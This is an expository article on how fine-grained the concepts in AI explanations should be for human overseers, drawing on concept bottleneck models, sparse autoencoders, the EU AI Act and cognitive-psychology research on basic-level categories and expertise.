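# Concept granularity in machine explanations and what human overseers can use

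## What concept granularity is and why overseers need it chosen well

Concept granularity is how finely a set of concepts divides its subject. Many methods explain what an artificial intelligence model did by naming concepts, which can be broad or narrow. For example, if a bird-recognition model sorting photographs for a wildlife survey keeps a picture of a small brown bird on a fence, the explanation given to a volunteer could be "animal", "bird", "house sparrow" or "notched tail". Each gives the volunteer a different idea of what the model will do next. If the reason is "bird", the model should also keep a picture of a pigeon, but not if the reason is "house sparrow". "Notched tail" doesn't settle whether the model would keep the pigeon, but it gives the volunteer something to check in the picture.

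A concept is a grouping that treats different things as the same for some purpose, usually with a name. A taxonomy arranges concepts by inclusion, so "house sparrow" falls under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". Psychologists usually distinguish three levels. "Animal" is superordinate (broad), "bird" is basic and "house sparrow" is subordinate (narrow). People prefer to name things at the basic level and usually recognise them fastest there, as Eleanor Rosch's experiments famously showed in the 1970s. Three levels are a simplification, because biologists classify the same sparrow by order, family, genus and species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) used that scheme to organise 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The collection, known as CUB, became the standard test for several of the methods below.

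### Four things called granularity

"Granularity" used alone means the level in a taxonomy. Moving from "animal" to "bird" to "house sparrow" narrows the group, but each term still refers to the whole creature. People also use the word for three other things, and it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

Dividing a concept into parts is different from dividing it into kinds. A tail is part of a sparrow, not a kind of sparrow, so narrowing "bird" never produces "tail". Parts also have their own taxonomies, since a notched tail is a kind of tail. The CUB bird dataset includes both structures. Besides the species, Wah and colleagues recorded 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of which describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, such as the 15 options for belly colour.

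The number of concepts shown also matters. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes an explanation of why a model classified a photograph as a bedroom. The explanation lists 37 concepts with their weights, from plus 4.2 for bed and minus 1.5 for coffee table down to minus 0.1 for flower. Nearly all are ordinary household words, so the list is hard to use mostly because it is long, although it also has separate entries for "chair" and "armchair".

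Dictionary size is a setting of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active units out of a large dictionary. Each unit is called a latent, and the dictionary size is the number of latents. Engineers set it before training, and the volunteer with the sparrow picture would never see it. Larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), so dictionary size and level often change together, though they don't have to.

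For the sparrow picture, each of the four can change while the other three stay the same. The dictionary sizes in the table are made up for illustration.

| What changes | Before | After | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the taxonomy | "bird" | "house sparrow" | One concept, whole animal, 4,000 latents |
| Part or whole | "house sparrow" | "notched tail" | One concept, a narrow term, 4,000 latents |
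| Number of concepts | "notched tail" | "notched tail", "brown wing", "cone-shaped beak" | Narrow terms for parts, 4,000 latents |
| Dictionary size | "house sparrow", from 4,000 latents | "house sparrow", from 64,000 latents | One concept, whole animal, same level |

The second row is only roughly right, because kinds of bird and kinds of tail belong to separate taxonomies whose levels may not correspond. The distinction between how many concepts an explanation uses and how specific they are still matters when interpreting the evidence. If an experiment finds that people cope better with 8 concepts than with 32, that result is about length and doesn't support choosing "bird" over "house sparrow".

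### Where the vocabulary comes from

A concept-based explanation accounts for a model's output or inner state in terms of named concepts, so it needs a vocabulary of concepts. In one family of methods, people choose that vocabulary in advance. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, a direction inside a network that represents a concept the user chooses. For the concept "notched tail", the user collects pictures of notched tails and a set of random pictures. About 30 pictures per concept were enough in some of the paper's experiments. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers the network computes, at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. The user can then test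 whether a small nudge along that vector raises the network's score for "house sparrow". The test computes ∇h · v, the dot product of the concept activation vector v and the gradient of the class score h with respect to the activations. The final figure is the fraction of house sparrow pictures for which this product is positive.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, whether or not the vector is meaningful. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against fresh random pictures, and discard a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The user controls the level of the concept by choosing the examples. If assorted tails replace the notched tails, the same procedure tests "tail". *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that these vectors can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with the vectors of other concepts, and dependent on where in the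 picture the concept appears.

A concept bottleneck model builds the list of concepts into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train one component, g, to turn a picture x into scores for a set list of concepts, and another, f, to turn those scores into the answer. The output is f(g(x)), so all the information behind the answer is supposed to pass through the concepts. Their bird model uses 112 of the CUB attributes, such as "notched tail", to choose among the 200 species. A person can overwrite a concept score and see how the answer changes. The best bottleneck version was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, with an error rate of 19.9% in identifying species, against 17.5%.

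A concept list written by people is easy to read, but an explanation that uses it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computes. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every picture of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared those labels with the original picture-by-picture annotations and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. If most pictures of a species are annotated "notched tail", every picture of that species gets the label, even one where a branch hides the tail. A model can then predict every concept label correctly by recognising the species and, in effect, looking up its attributes.

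Something like this seems to happen. When Saralajew and colleagues forced each concept score to depend on one small patch of the image, so that they could trace the evidence, models trained on the species-wide labels used the bird's head as a proxy for concepts about the body, wings and tail. The volunteer could read "notched tail" on the screen when the network had responded to a head. The accuracy figures suggest the same. Classifiers that received only the human annotations for each picture named the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models report 70% or more. That comparison is rough, since a single crowd worker annotated each picture and an image model may pick up real detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

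People no longer always write the list of concepts themselves. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which a language model proposes concepts that would help tell the classes apart, and a model trained on both images and text then annotates the training pictures. The designers still settle the list before training begins. In the paper's tests, the machine annotations could differ noticeably from the experts', even when the experts had supplied the vocabulary.

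SAEs reverse the order, since training finds the units before they are described in words. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanics in *Position*. The SAE encodes a vector of activations x from the model under study as another vector z, often longer than x, in which only a few entries may be nonzero, and then decodes z into an approximation of x. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation, while either a penalty on the entries of z or a rule that keeps only the K largest enforces sparsity. Sparsity reflects the idea that a collection of texts or images spans many concepts while any single item contains only a few. In practice, many entries of z, called latents, do respond to one recognisable thing.

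Latents don't come with names, and there are too many for people to name by hand. In automatic labelling, a language model reads texts that activate a latent strongly and texts that do not, then writes a label for what the strongly activating texts have in common. To grade the label, researchers have a language model mark further texts for the concept and measure how well the marks agree with the latent's activity. Nobody chooses how specific a label should be, and the labels vary widely in specificity. Those that Peng and colleagues collect from several SAEs include "Drugs or drug-related topics", "Rabbit", "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

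The same approach works on images. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses an SAE to find units in a vision model, names each unit, and uses the named units as the concepts of a bottleneck model. In one test, the model only had to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but its bird concepts were typically the names of particular types of bird, finer than the task required.

The same neuron can get a more or less specific label depending on the annotated images used to label it. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition model twice, using the same method with two different collections of annotated images. Neuron 9 was labelled "plant" with one collection and "potted plant" with the other, a mild difference in granularity. For 60 of the 123 neurons, the two labels were very different, such as "pool table" and "horse" for neuron 239.

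### What overseers have to do

An overseer is a person who must judge, correct or stop an AI system based on what they can see of it. Examples include a radiologist grading knee X-rays with a model's help, a content moderator reviewing posts that a classifier flagged, a safety auditor looking for dangerous behaviour in a model, and a member of the public contesting an automated loan decision. Overseers differ a good deal in expertise, available time and access to the system.

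The auditor's main job is to predict what the model will output on cases nobody has tried yet. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this directly by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the model's output. In the bird survey, an auditor who reads "animal" would expect the model to keep a picture of a squirrel. If the model responds only to sparrows, that prediction is wrong even though the explanation is true of the picture.

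Moderators and clinicians have to spot errors one case at a time. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who realises that what the model counted as a bone spur is an artefact in the image. She knows where to look because the concept is "bone spur" and not something broader like "joint problem". A loan applicant has less information, but she also needs specific concepts. She could dispute "missed payment in March" if it were false, but "financial risk" is too vague to dispute.

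After spotting an error, the overseer must decide whether to intervene. The radiologist can set the bone spur score to zero and let the model recompute the severity of the arthritis. Koh and colleagues found that simulated corrections of this kind substantially improved accuracy. Faithfulness matters here too, because a score may track something other than the concept it is named for. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if the "curved beak" score actually tracks the whole species, the rest of the model has learned to use it as evidence of species, so a person who corrects it after looking at the beak unknowingly changes the model's evidence of species. They did not test such corrections.

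European law will soon require some providers to make this work possible. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
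- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt.

This article of the AI Act covers only people with an assigned oversight role, so it does not help the loan applicant. It also does not specify how fine-grained an explanation should be. An interpretation tool could output either "animal" or "notched tail", and the law leaves it to providers to work out which one leads to a correct interpretation. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The granularity of an explanation is one such design choice.

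Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the 2026 amending law (on EUR-Lex), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

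There are four main views on which level to use. Some people would show "bird" on the screen, using the everyday basic level, because people name and recognise things most easily at that level. Others would fit the level to the person and the decision, so a survey volunteer might see "bird" and a sparrow specialist might see "notched tail". A third group would report the model's own units, however broad or narrow, because they think a tidier vocabulary misdescribes the computation. A fourth group would coin new words, since a model may have concepts that no existing word names.

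## The case for the everyday basic level

Everyday basic-level words are practical for explanations because a designer often doesn't know who the readers will be. Volunteers, moderators and loan applicants have had no training in a model's vocabulary, but they learned words such as "bird", "chair" and "car" as small children. According to the theory behind the basic level, these words also give more information for the effort than broader or narrower ones. If that is right, a designer needs a special reason to use anything else.

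The theory comes from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), which reports twelve experiments on how people describe, recognise and name ordinary things. In this theory, people want a category to predict as much as possible about its members, which favours many narrow categories. For example, people can predict a bird's size, colour and song better if they know it is a house sparrow. But people can't keep track of every difference, and most differences are irrelevant to what they are doing, which favours a few broad categories.

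The compromise works because attributes, the properties people list for a category, come in bundles. For example, creatures with feathers are much more likely than creatures with fur to have wings. Someone who knows that a thing fits one of these bundles can infer its other attributes. Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level is the broadest level at which categories still match the bundles.

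### What people list, recognise and say

To look for the bundles, Rosch and colleagues took 90 object names from nine taxonomies and gave 200 psychology students a minute and a half per name to list every attribute they could think of. Each student saw nine names, all at the same level, so nobody compared "furniture" directly with "chair". The researchers kept an attribute only if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name had listed it. Seven judges then checked the lists, and the researchers added or removed an attribute only when all seven agreed.

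The table gives the number of attributes left after this check for the six taxonomies that fitted the prediction.

| Taxonomy | Superordinate name | Basic names (average) | Subordinate names (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |

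Most of the gain in attributes comes from moving from the superordinate name to the basic one. "Furniture" had no attributes, while "chair", "table" and "lamp" averaged seven. Narrowing further to names like "kitchen chair" added less than one. Vehicles followed this pattern less closely, since names like "city bus" added about five. In the other three taxonomies (trees, fish and birds), the broad name already behaved like a basic one, so "bird" counts as basic, although the researchers had expected "sparrow" to be the basic name.

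The lists might only reflect how people store words in memory. To check, two more people described 20 actual examples of each of nine kinds of object, such as chairs at home and fish in an aquarium. They listed nearly the same attributes.

Another test used shapes instead of descriptions. The researchers traced the outlines of photographed objects, scaled them to the same size and measured how far pairs of outlines overlapped. For 15 of 16 basic categories, members overlapped more with each other than with other things from the same superordinate category. Two cars, for example, overlapped more than a car and a motorcycle. Subordinate categories increased the overlap again, but by much less. When the researchers averaged two outlines from the same basic category, people named the object correctly 78% of the time. When they averaged outlines from different basic categories, such as a chair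 and a table, people could pick out the superordinate category "furniture" no better than chance unless they recognised one of the two objects.

The naming results were the most lopsided. People wrote about 1,600 names for pictures of 54 objects, and all but 23 were at the basic level. They knew the alternatives, since others from the same student population made no mistakes with the superordinate names and matched most subordinate names to the right picture. Word frequency doesn't explain the preference. In nine of the 15 comparisons the researchers could make, the superordinate word was more common in written English, but people still preferred the basic-level name.

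In one version of the naming task, the packet held two pictures of each kind of object, such as a kitchen chair and a living-room chair. The word "chair" did not distinguish the two, yet people wrote it just as often. This was reasonable, since the instructions asked only for the object's name. Still, designers of explanations can't assume that the first word that comes to mind will draw the distinction the reader needs.

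People were also quickest to confirm basic names. In one experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. Correct "yes" answers took 535 milliseconds on average for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate names. Young children also do better with basic categories. Three-year-olds looked at three pictures and had to pick the two that showed "the same kind of thing". They were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic category, such as two cats, and 55% of the time when it shared only a superordinate one. The children's results support the claim that basic categories need no special training.

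### How to measure the best level

Rosch and colleagues explained these results with cue validity, the probability P(c|f) that a thing belongs to category c given that it has attribute f. Wings are a good cue for "bird" because most things with wings are birds. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of the validities of its attributes. Rosch and colleagues argued that this sum is highest at the basic level, because members of a superordinate category have few attributes in common, and subordinate categories share most of their attributes with their neighbours, as kitchen chairs do with living-room chairs.

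As a probability, though, cue validity always favours the broadest category. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Rosch and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a footnote, where they wrote that the cue validity of a category is not a true probability but a psychological measure of how many cues the category offers and how rarely those cues mislead. They did not give a formula for this measure.

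The psychologist Gregory Murphy made the criticism in 1982. Corter and Gluck discussed it in *Explaining Basic Categories* (1992) and noted that the reverse probability, P(f|c), the chance that a member of the category has the attribute, has the opposite fault. It tends to favour the narrowest category, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general is. Another researcher had suggested multiplying the two probabilities. Corter and Gluck accepted that the product can be highest at an intermediate level, but saw no reason to maximise a product in particular.

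*Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (Gluck and Corter, 1985) introduced category utility, which measures how much better a person can predict a thing's attributes after learning its category. Suppose someone has to guess whether an unseen thing has attribute f, and knows only how common f is. People in such experiments tend to guess "yes" about as often as "yes" is true. The chance that the thing has f and the person guesses "yes" is then P(f) × P(f), or P(f)². If the person learns that the thing belongs to category c, the chance becomes P(f|c)². The difference is how much knowing the category improves prediction of f. This gain only occurs when a member of c turns up, so category utility multiplies it by P(c), the share of things that belong to c.

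Adding up the gains over all attributes gives the score for one category. The score for a whole level is the average over its K categories:

CU = (1/K) Σ_c P(c) Σ_f [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

A simple example has eight animals: two robins, two crows, two trout and two bass. All the birds have wings and beaks, and all the fish have fins and gills. Each species also has one attribute of its own, such as the robin's red breast. That makes eight attributes, and only their presence counts.

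Before anyone mentions a category, the four attributes of birds and fish each have a probability of 1/2, and the four species attributes each have a probability of 1/4. The squares of these probabilities add up to a baseline of 4 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16 = 1.25. For "bird", wings and beak are certain, the robin's and the crow's own attributes each have a probability of 1/2, and the rest are impossible, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. For "robin", three attributes are certain and the rest are impossible, so the sum is 3.

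| Level | P(c) for each category | Sum of squares | Gain over 1.25 | Score (gain × P(c)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| "Bird", "fish" | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| The four species | 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.4375 |

The categories within each level have equal scores here, so averaging changes nothing. "Animal" scores zero because everything in the example is an animal. When "robin" applies, it helps more than "bird", but less than twice as much, and it applies half as often, so the middle level scores highest. Counting absent attributes as well ("no gills") would double every score without changing the order.

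Which level scores highest depends on the attributes included in the sum. If each species had five attributes of its own instead of one, the species level would score 1.1875 and the "bird" and "fish" level 1.125, so someone who knows a great deal about each species may have a different best level. The formula also treats every attribute as equally worth predicting, but an overseer often cares about one attribute far more than the rest. If all that mattered was whether an animal had a red breast, the species level would again score higher, at about 0.047 against 0.031.

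Rosch noted another problem two years after the experiments, in *Principles of Categorization*. Some of the attributes people had listed already presupposed the categories. "Seat" means little until a person knows that the object is a chair, and a piano is "large" only by the standards of furniture. If people partly define attributes to fit the categories they already have, a score based on those attributes can't fully explain why they have those categories.

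Even so, category utility has held up reasonably well. Corter and Gluck report that it picked out the basic level in both natural and artificial taxonomies. The artificial ones help separate the effect of category structure from the effect of everyday basic words, which tend to be short, familiar and learned early. In experiments with invented categories and names, people still learned or named the middle level fastest when its members shared the right pattern of attributes, so familiar words can't fully explain the basic level's advantage.

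*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a computer model that learns a taxonomy from examples. The model arranges its concepts to carry as much information as possible about the examples' attributes. It matched human results in several classic experiments at least as well as earlier models did, but those experiments tested how people classify new items, not which level they prefer. To predict a missing attribute, the model combines up to 100 concepts from different parts of its taxonomy rather than settling on a single level, and gives more weight to the informative ones. Good prediction may therefore not need a single best level, although a one-word label does.

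### Parts that a reader can check

Category utility counts all kinds of attributes alike. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, reanalyzed the attribute lists from the 1976 study, separating parts, such as the handle of a screwdriver, from other attributes. Across the six taxonomies in the table above, parts made up 20% of the attributes listed for superordinate names, 64% for basic names and 60% for subordinate names. The attributes added between the superordinate and basic levels are largely parts.

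Tversky and Hemenway argued that parts explain why so many different tests identify the same level. A part has both an appearance and a use. A handle, for example, is long, thin and roughly hand-sized, and is used for grasping. Parts largely determine an object's outline, which would account for the shape results. People also direct most of their actions at parts, which fits another of the 1976 experiments, in which people described much the same movements for using any kind of chair but hardly any for furniture in general.

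The best reason to use basic words in an explanation of a picture may be that they tell people which parts to look for. A volunteer who reads "bird" knows to look for a beak and wings, and can see whether they are there. "Animal" suggests much less to look for. But subordinate categories mostly share their parts and differ in other ways. A house sparrow and a pigeon both have a beak, wings and a tail, so a volunteer telling them apart needs the colour, size or shape of those parts, which "bird" doesn't supply.

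Parts may not be essential, however. Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, invented categories of rectangular patterns that differed in size, colour, border and texture but had no consistent parts. People still showed a basic-level advantage. In other experiments, he found that attributes such as colour and size could eliminate the advantage when they conflicted with the parts. He concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. Tversky and Hemenway objected that the patterns were too unnatural to show how people treat real objects. Murphy replied that this objection seemed to assume an answer to the question being tested, and that experiments with other materials might settle it. Human overseers of AI need many concepts that have no visible parts. If Murphy is right, those concepts could still have a basic level.

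### The proposal for AI

In *Research Agenda for Basic Explainable AI*, Lukyanenko, Castellanos and colleagues (2021) propose using basic categories to explain AI systems to non-experts. They complain that most explanation methods ignore the people who will read the explanations. They also point out that EU data protection law requires companies to give customers, whose backgrounds vary widely, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in their programs. They add that even a child could ask a driverless car why it did something and understand the reply, because children know basic categories.

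Their example is a system that advises a homeowner. In basic terms, the AI "recommends to sell the house because prices may increase next year". Without them, the explanation is "valuation of real-estate is expected to soar". The first version is easier to read, but the two differ in more than granularity. The first also uses plainer words, includes the recommendation, and makes a weaker forecast ("may increase" rather than "expected to soar"). (It also isn't clear why a price rise next year would be a reason to sell now.) A fair test of granularity would change only the level, comparing "the model kept this picture because it shows a bird" with "the model kept this picture because it shows a house sparrow".

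The proposal would introduce basic categories either by rewriting only the explanation or by building the categories into the model, for instance by merging all the bird species in the training data into "bird". The second approach changes what the model can do as well as what people read about it. If a survey model were trained only on "bird", nothing in its training would require it to distinguish a sparrow from a pigeon.

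Lukyanenko and colleagues acknowledge that replacing "blue footed booby" with "bird" loses precision, and that choosing suitable categories for a multicultural audience needs separate research. They expect the quickest benefits for global explanations, which describe a whole model, and significantly more difficulty with local ones, which explain a single decision and may need specialist terms. This is a problem for human oversight, because the radiologist, the moderator and the loan applicant all deal with single decisions.

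To get round this, they suggest putting basic categories in a middle layer and letting the reader ask for more detail. Using the basic level as a starting point seems easier to defend than making it the only level, since a reader who needs "house sparrow" can still get it. However, this only works if the reader realises that "bird" has left something out.

The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiment in which people used such explanations. The support it cites comes from psychology and from the researchers' earlier work on databases and interfaces. One technique from that work, which they had evaluated for comprehension, simplifies a diagram by grouping "merchandise manager" and "logistics manager" under "manager". A clearer diagram is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such explanations help an auditor predict what a model will do. The 1976 experiments don't show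 this either, because they tested how people named and recognised objects.

### Seeing the animal before the bird

Later experiments challenged the idea that people always recognise things first at the basic level. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, flashed photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger as fast as they could if they saw a target. In some blocks the target was any animal, and in others only a bird or only a dog. People took about 390 milliseconds on average to respond to an animal, 434 to a bird and 452 to a dog, even though the experiments used the same bird and dog pictures in both kinds of block.

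People's speed and accuracy depended heavily on the non-target pictures. In the bird and dog blocks, half of these pictures showed other animals, which caused at least 90% of the false alarms. A second series varied the share of other animals while people looked for dogs. When no other animals appeared, people responded to dogs in 391 milliseconds, about as fast as they responded to animals in general. The time rose to 459 milliseconds when half of the non-target pictures showed other animals, and to 478 when all of them did.

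Macé and colleagues think earlier experiments favoured the basic level because they involved words, and "bird" comes to mind faster than "animal". In their own task, people looked for one kind of target throughout a block and had no name to retrieve. The choice of alternatives may also have contributed. In the 1976 experiment, every false name came from a different superordinate category, so a student who had just heard "chair" never had to reject a picture of a table, which is the kind of comparison that slowed people down in the later study.

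Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025) found the superordinate advantage again in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*. Their 20 participants were faster and more accurate at deciding whether a picture showed an animal than whether it showed a bird. They also trained a classifier to tell from electrical activity recorded at the scalp whether a person was looking at a bird or some other animal. The classifier could barely do this when people were looking for animals in general, but it did better when they were looking for birds. This difference between the tasks appeared about a quarter of a second after the picture did. People's brains seem to separate birds from other animals more sharply when the task requires it.

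This does little to weaken the case for basic words on a screen, because a volunteer reads an explanation over seconds and the basic level does best in tasks that involve words. It does weaken the argument that people first see the world in basic categories. It also suggests that the difficulty of a judgement depends on the alternatives a person has to rule out. Thinking of "bird" quickly does not help a volunteer who must tell sparrows from other small birds.

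### Concepts without an agreed taxonomy

The more serious problem is that overseers often deal with abstract concepts such as deception or credit risk, and Rosch and colleagues limited their claims to concrete objects. They pointed out that sitting down is what a chair is for, but the hand movements a person makes with a cheque have little to do with what a cheque is for. Shape and movement are even less related to the meaning of ideas such as causality or democracy. Two of the main tests for a basic level, a common outline and common movements, therefore can't be applied to "deception".

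There is some evidence of basic levels beyond objects. Rosch asked students in a seminar to list what they had done on a particular day, and they wrote entries such as making coffee, taking a shower and going to statistics class. Nobody listed steps as small as squeezing toothpaste onto a brush or grouped several activities as getting out of the house. For days further back, they remembered fewer activities but described them in units of the same size. Rosch called this more like a pilot study than an experiment, but Murphy cites later studies, from 1979 to 1990, that found a basic level for events, personality types and computer programs. Tversky and Hemenway suggested that their account could extend to events and scenes, since these also have parts.

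Events and computer programs resemble what many overseers see more than birds do. Someone reviewing a software agent's actions might find "edited the settings file" more useful than "worked on the project" or a list of keystrokes, much as the students preferred "making coffee". This is a guess by analogy, because the students were describing their own familiar routines, not a machine's behaviour.

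Deception is harder because people don't agree on what its kinds are. One auditor might divide it by method, into false statements, omissions and misleading hints, and another by purpose, into deception to avoid correction, to please the user or to gain access. Both divisions are sensible, and neither has an obvious middle level that corresponds to "bird". The 1976 study avoided this difficulty through its choice of materials. A basic-level name qualified only if all five judges gave it the same single superordinate and all five listed at least two common subordinates. The researchers also left out broad categories that cut across many others, such as food. Those rules would probably have excluded "deception". The study found strong agreement about things chosen partly because people already agreed on how to classify them.

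Category utility doesn't need visible parts or everyday names, so in principle it could still pick a level. But someone would first have to supply the candidate categories, the cases and the attributes worth predicting. With credit risk, the formula could give one level for the lender and another for the applicant. The lender mainly wants to predict whether the applicant will repay, and "unstable income" might be enough for that, while the applicant needs a reason specific enough to dispute.

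## The case for fitting the level to the person and the decision

If a lender and a loan applicant need different reasons for the same decision, no single level can serve them both. People who hold the second view treat this as the normal case and think the right level depends on what the overseer already knows and what she has to decide. "Notched tail" is useful to a sparrow specialist because she knows which birds have one. A volunteer who only has to throw out pictures of empty fences can work with "bird", even if he could name many species.

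### What experts know about narrow categories

Rosch and colleagues suspected that the basic level might depend on how much a person knows. One of their participants, an aeroplane mechanic, answered questions about aeroplanes quite differently from everyone else. The researchers wondered whether a fish scientist would know enough about trout and salmon to treat "trout" and "salmon" as the basic names.

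Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested the idea on 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts from local clubs, all with at least ten years' experience. Nobody was an expert in both fields, so each group served as novices in the other's. The design is strong because the same people supplied both the expert and the novice results, so differences in age, memory or patience can't easily explain the gap.

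The experts had two minutes per name to list attributes of "animal", "dog", "bird", four dog breeds and four bird species. An attribute counted as new only if the person had not already listed it for a broader name, so "has wings" didn't count for "robin" if the person had listed it for "bird". Judges then sorted the attributes into behaviours, parts, and size or colour. The table gives the sum of the averages for these three kinds.

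| Who described what | New attributes for "dog" or "bird" | New attributes per breed or species |
|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Bird experts, birds | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Dog experts, birds | 8.2 | 5.9 |

The experts had more to add than the novices about beagles and robins, but not about "dog" or "bird". They added as many attributes at this more specific level as they had listed one level up. Most of these attributes were also useful for telling breeds or species apart, since about three quarters appeared for only one of the four breeds or species.

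Dog experts listed more parts than novices did. Bird experts listed more behaviours, such as where a bird lives and how it feeds, and more often described a part instead of just naming it. Among all participants, 78% of the parts listed for a breed or species came with a description, as in "floppy ears", against 14% of those listed for "dog" or "bird". Most attributes in the CUB dataset are also described parts, such as "notched tail", so a bottleneck model trained on them already gives explanations in vocabulary closer to an expert's than a volunteer's. These explanations still leave out much of what bird experts rely on, because behaviours made up over half of the experts' new attributes for a species, and a still photograph shows few of them.

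When Tanaka and Taylor asked dog and bird experts to name pictures as quickly as possible, the experts used the breed or species name 57% of the time in their own field and 21% of the time in the other. Lack of vocabulary doesn't explain the difference, since they could nearly always give the narrower name in the other field when asked for it afterwards. Bird experts used the species name for 74% of bird pictures, while dog experts used the breed name for only 40% of dog pictures. Both groups had ten years of experience, and Tanaka and Taylor think they differed because identifying species is most of what a birdwatcher does, whereas dog experts tend to train, groom and breed one or two breeds.

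The third test measured how quickly people could confirm that a name matched a picture. In their own field, bird experts and dog experts were about as fast with the narrow name as with the basic one. Bird experts took 635 milliseconds to confirm a species and 616 to confirm "bird", while dog experts took 608 for a breed and 630 for "dog". Outside their field, both groups were slower with the narrow name. Bird experts took 731 milliseconds for a breed of dog and 638 for "dog", and dog experts took 824 for a species of bird and 737 for "bird".

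The speed test made narrow names fairly easy to judge, because everyone saw a list of the 16 breeds and species beforehand and the wrong names belonged to animals that looked quite different from the one in the picture. Rejecting "crow" for a robin is easier than telling two brown sparrows apart. Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023) set the harder task in *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*. They showed 15 bird experts and 15 novices pairs of grey photographs from the same family, such as a song sparrow and a chipping sparrow, and asked whether the species was the same. In some trials, a mask that followed the person's gaze hid whatever they looked at directly. Among the fastest responses, the mask impaired the experts less than the novices, which suggests that experts take in more of the bird at a glance. A one-part explanation such as "notched tail"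 may therefore leave out some of what an expert uses, even when it is at the right level.

### How much knowledge it takes

Category utility can show how knowledge might move the best level. In the earlier example of robins, crows, trout and bass, "bird" and "fish" scored higher than the species names when each species had one attribute of its own. Let n be the number of such attributes that a person knows for each species. The scores are then:

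"Bird" and "fish": 0.5 + n/8

The four species: 0.25 + 3n/16

The species score starts lower but rises faster as n increases. The two levels tie at 1.0 when n = 4, which is why the species scored higher in the earlier variation, where n = 5. "Bird" is the better level for someone who knows the robin only by its red breast, and "robin" is better for someone who also knows its song, nest, eggs and flight.

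The tie comes at four only because the example is so small. With m species in each group instead of two, and all else equal, the levels tie at n = 2m. Ten species of bird and ten of fish would need 20 attributes per species to tie, because each species name would apply to fewer animals and so be useful less often. By this measure, even a very good birdwatcher may never know enough for the species level to overtake "bird". The calculation assumes that no two species share any of the extra attributes, but woodpeckers have a lot in common, which would favour a level between "bird" and species.

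The evidence fits this more modest picture. In 1997, Johnson and Mervis reported six experiments on songbird expertise, in which the original basic level remained privileged. Other researchers cite the same work as evidence that experts have a lower basic level. Both readings can be right if a narrower level gains an advantage and the original level keeps its own. Tanaka and Taylor similarly concluded from their results that expertise makes narrow categories easier to reach but does not create a second basic level. Even for someone who knows a lot about collies, "dog" is still the broadest category whose members have similar shapes.

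An expert reading an explanation can therefore understand "house sparrow" with little extra effort, and she has no trouble with "bird" either. Her expertise removes one objection to narrow labels, but whether she needs them depends on what she is deciding.

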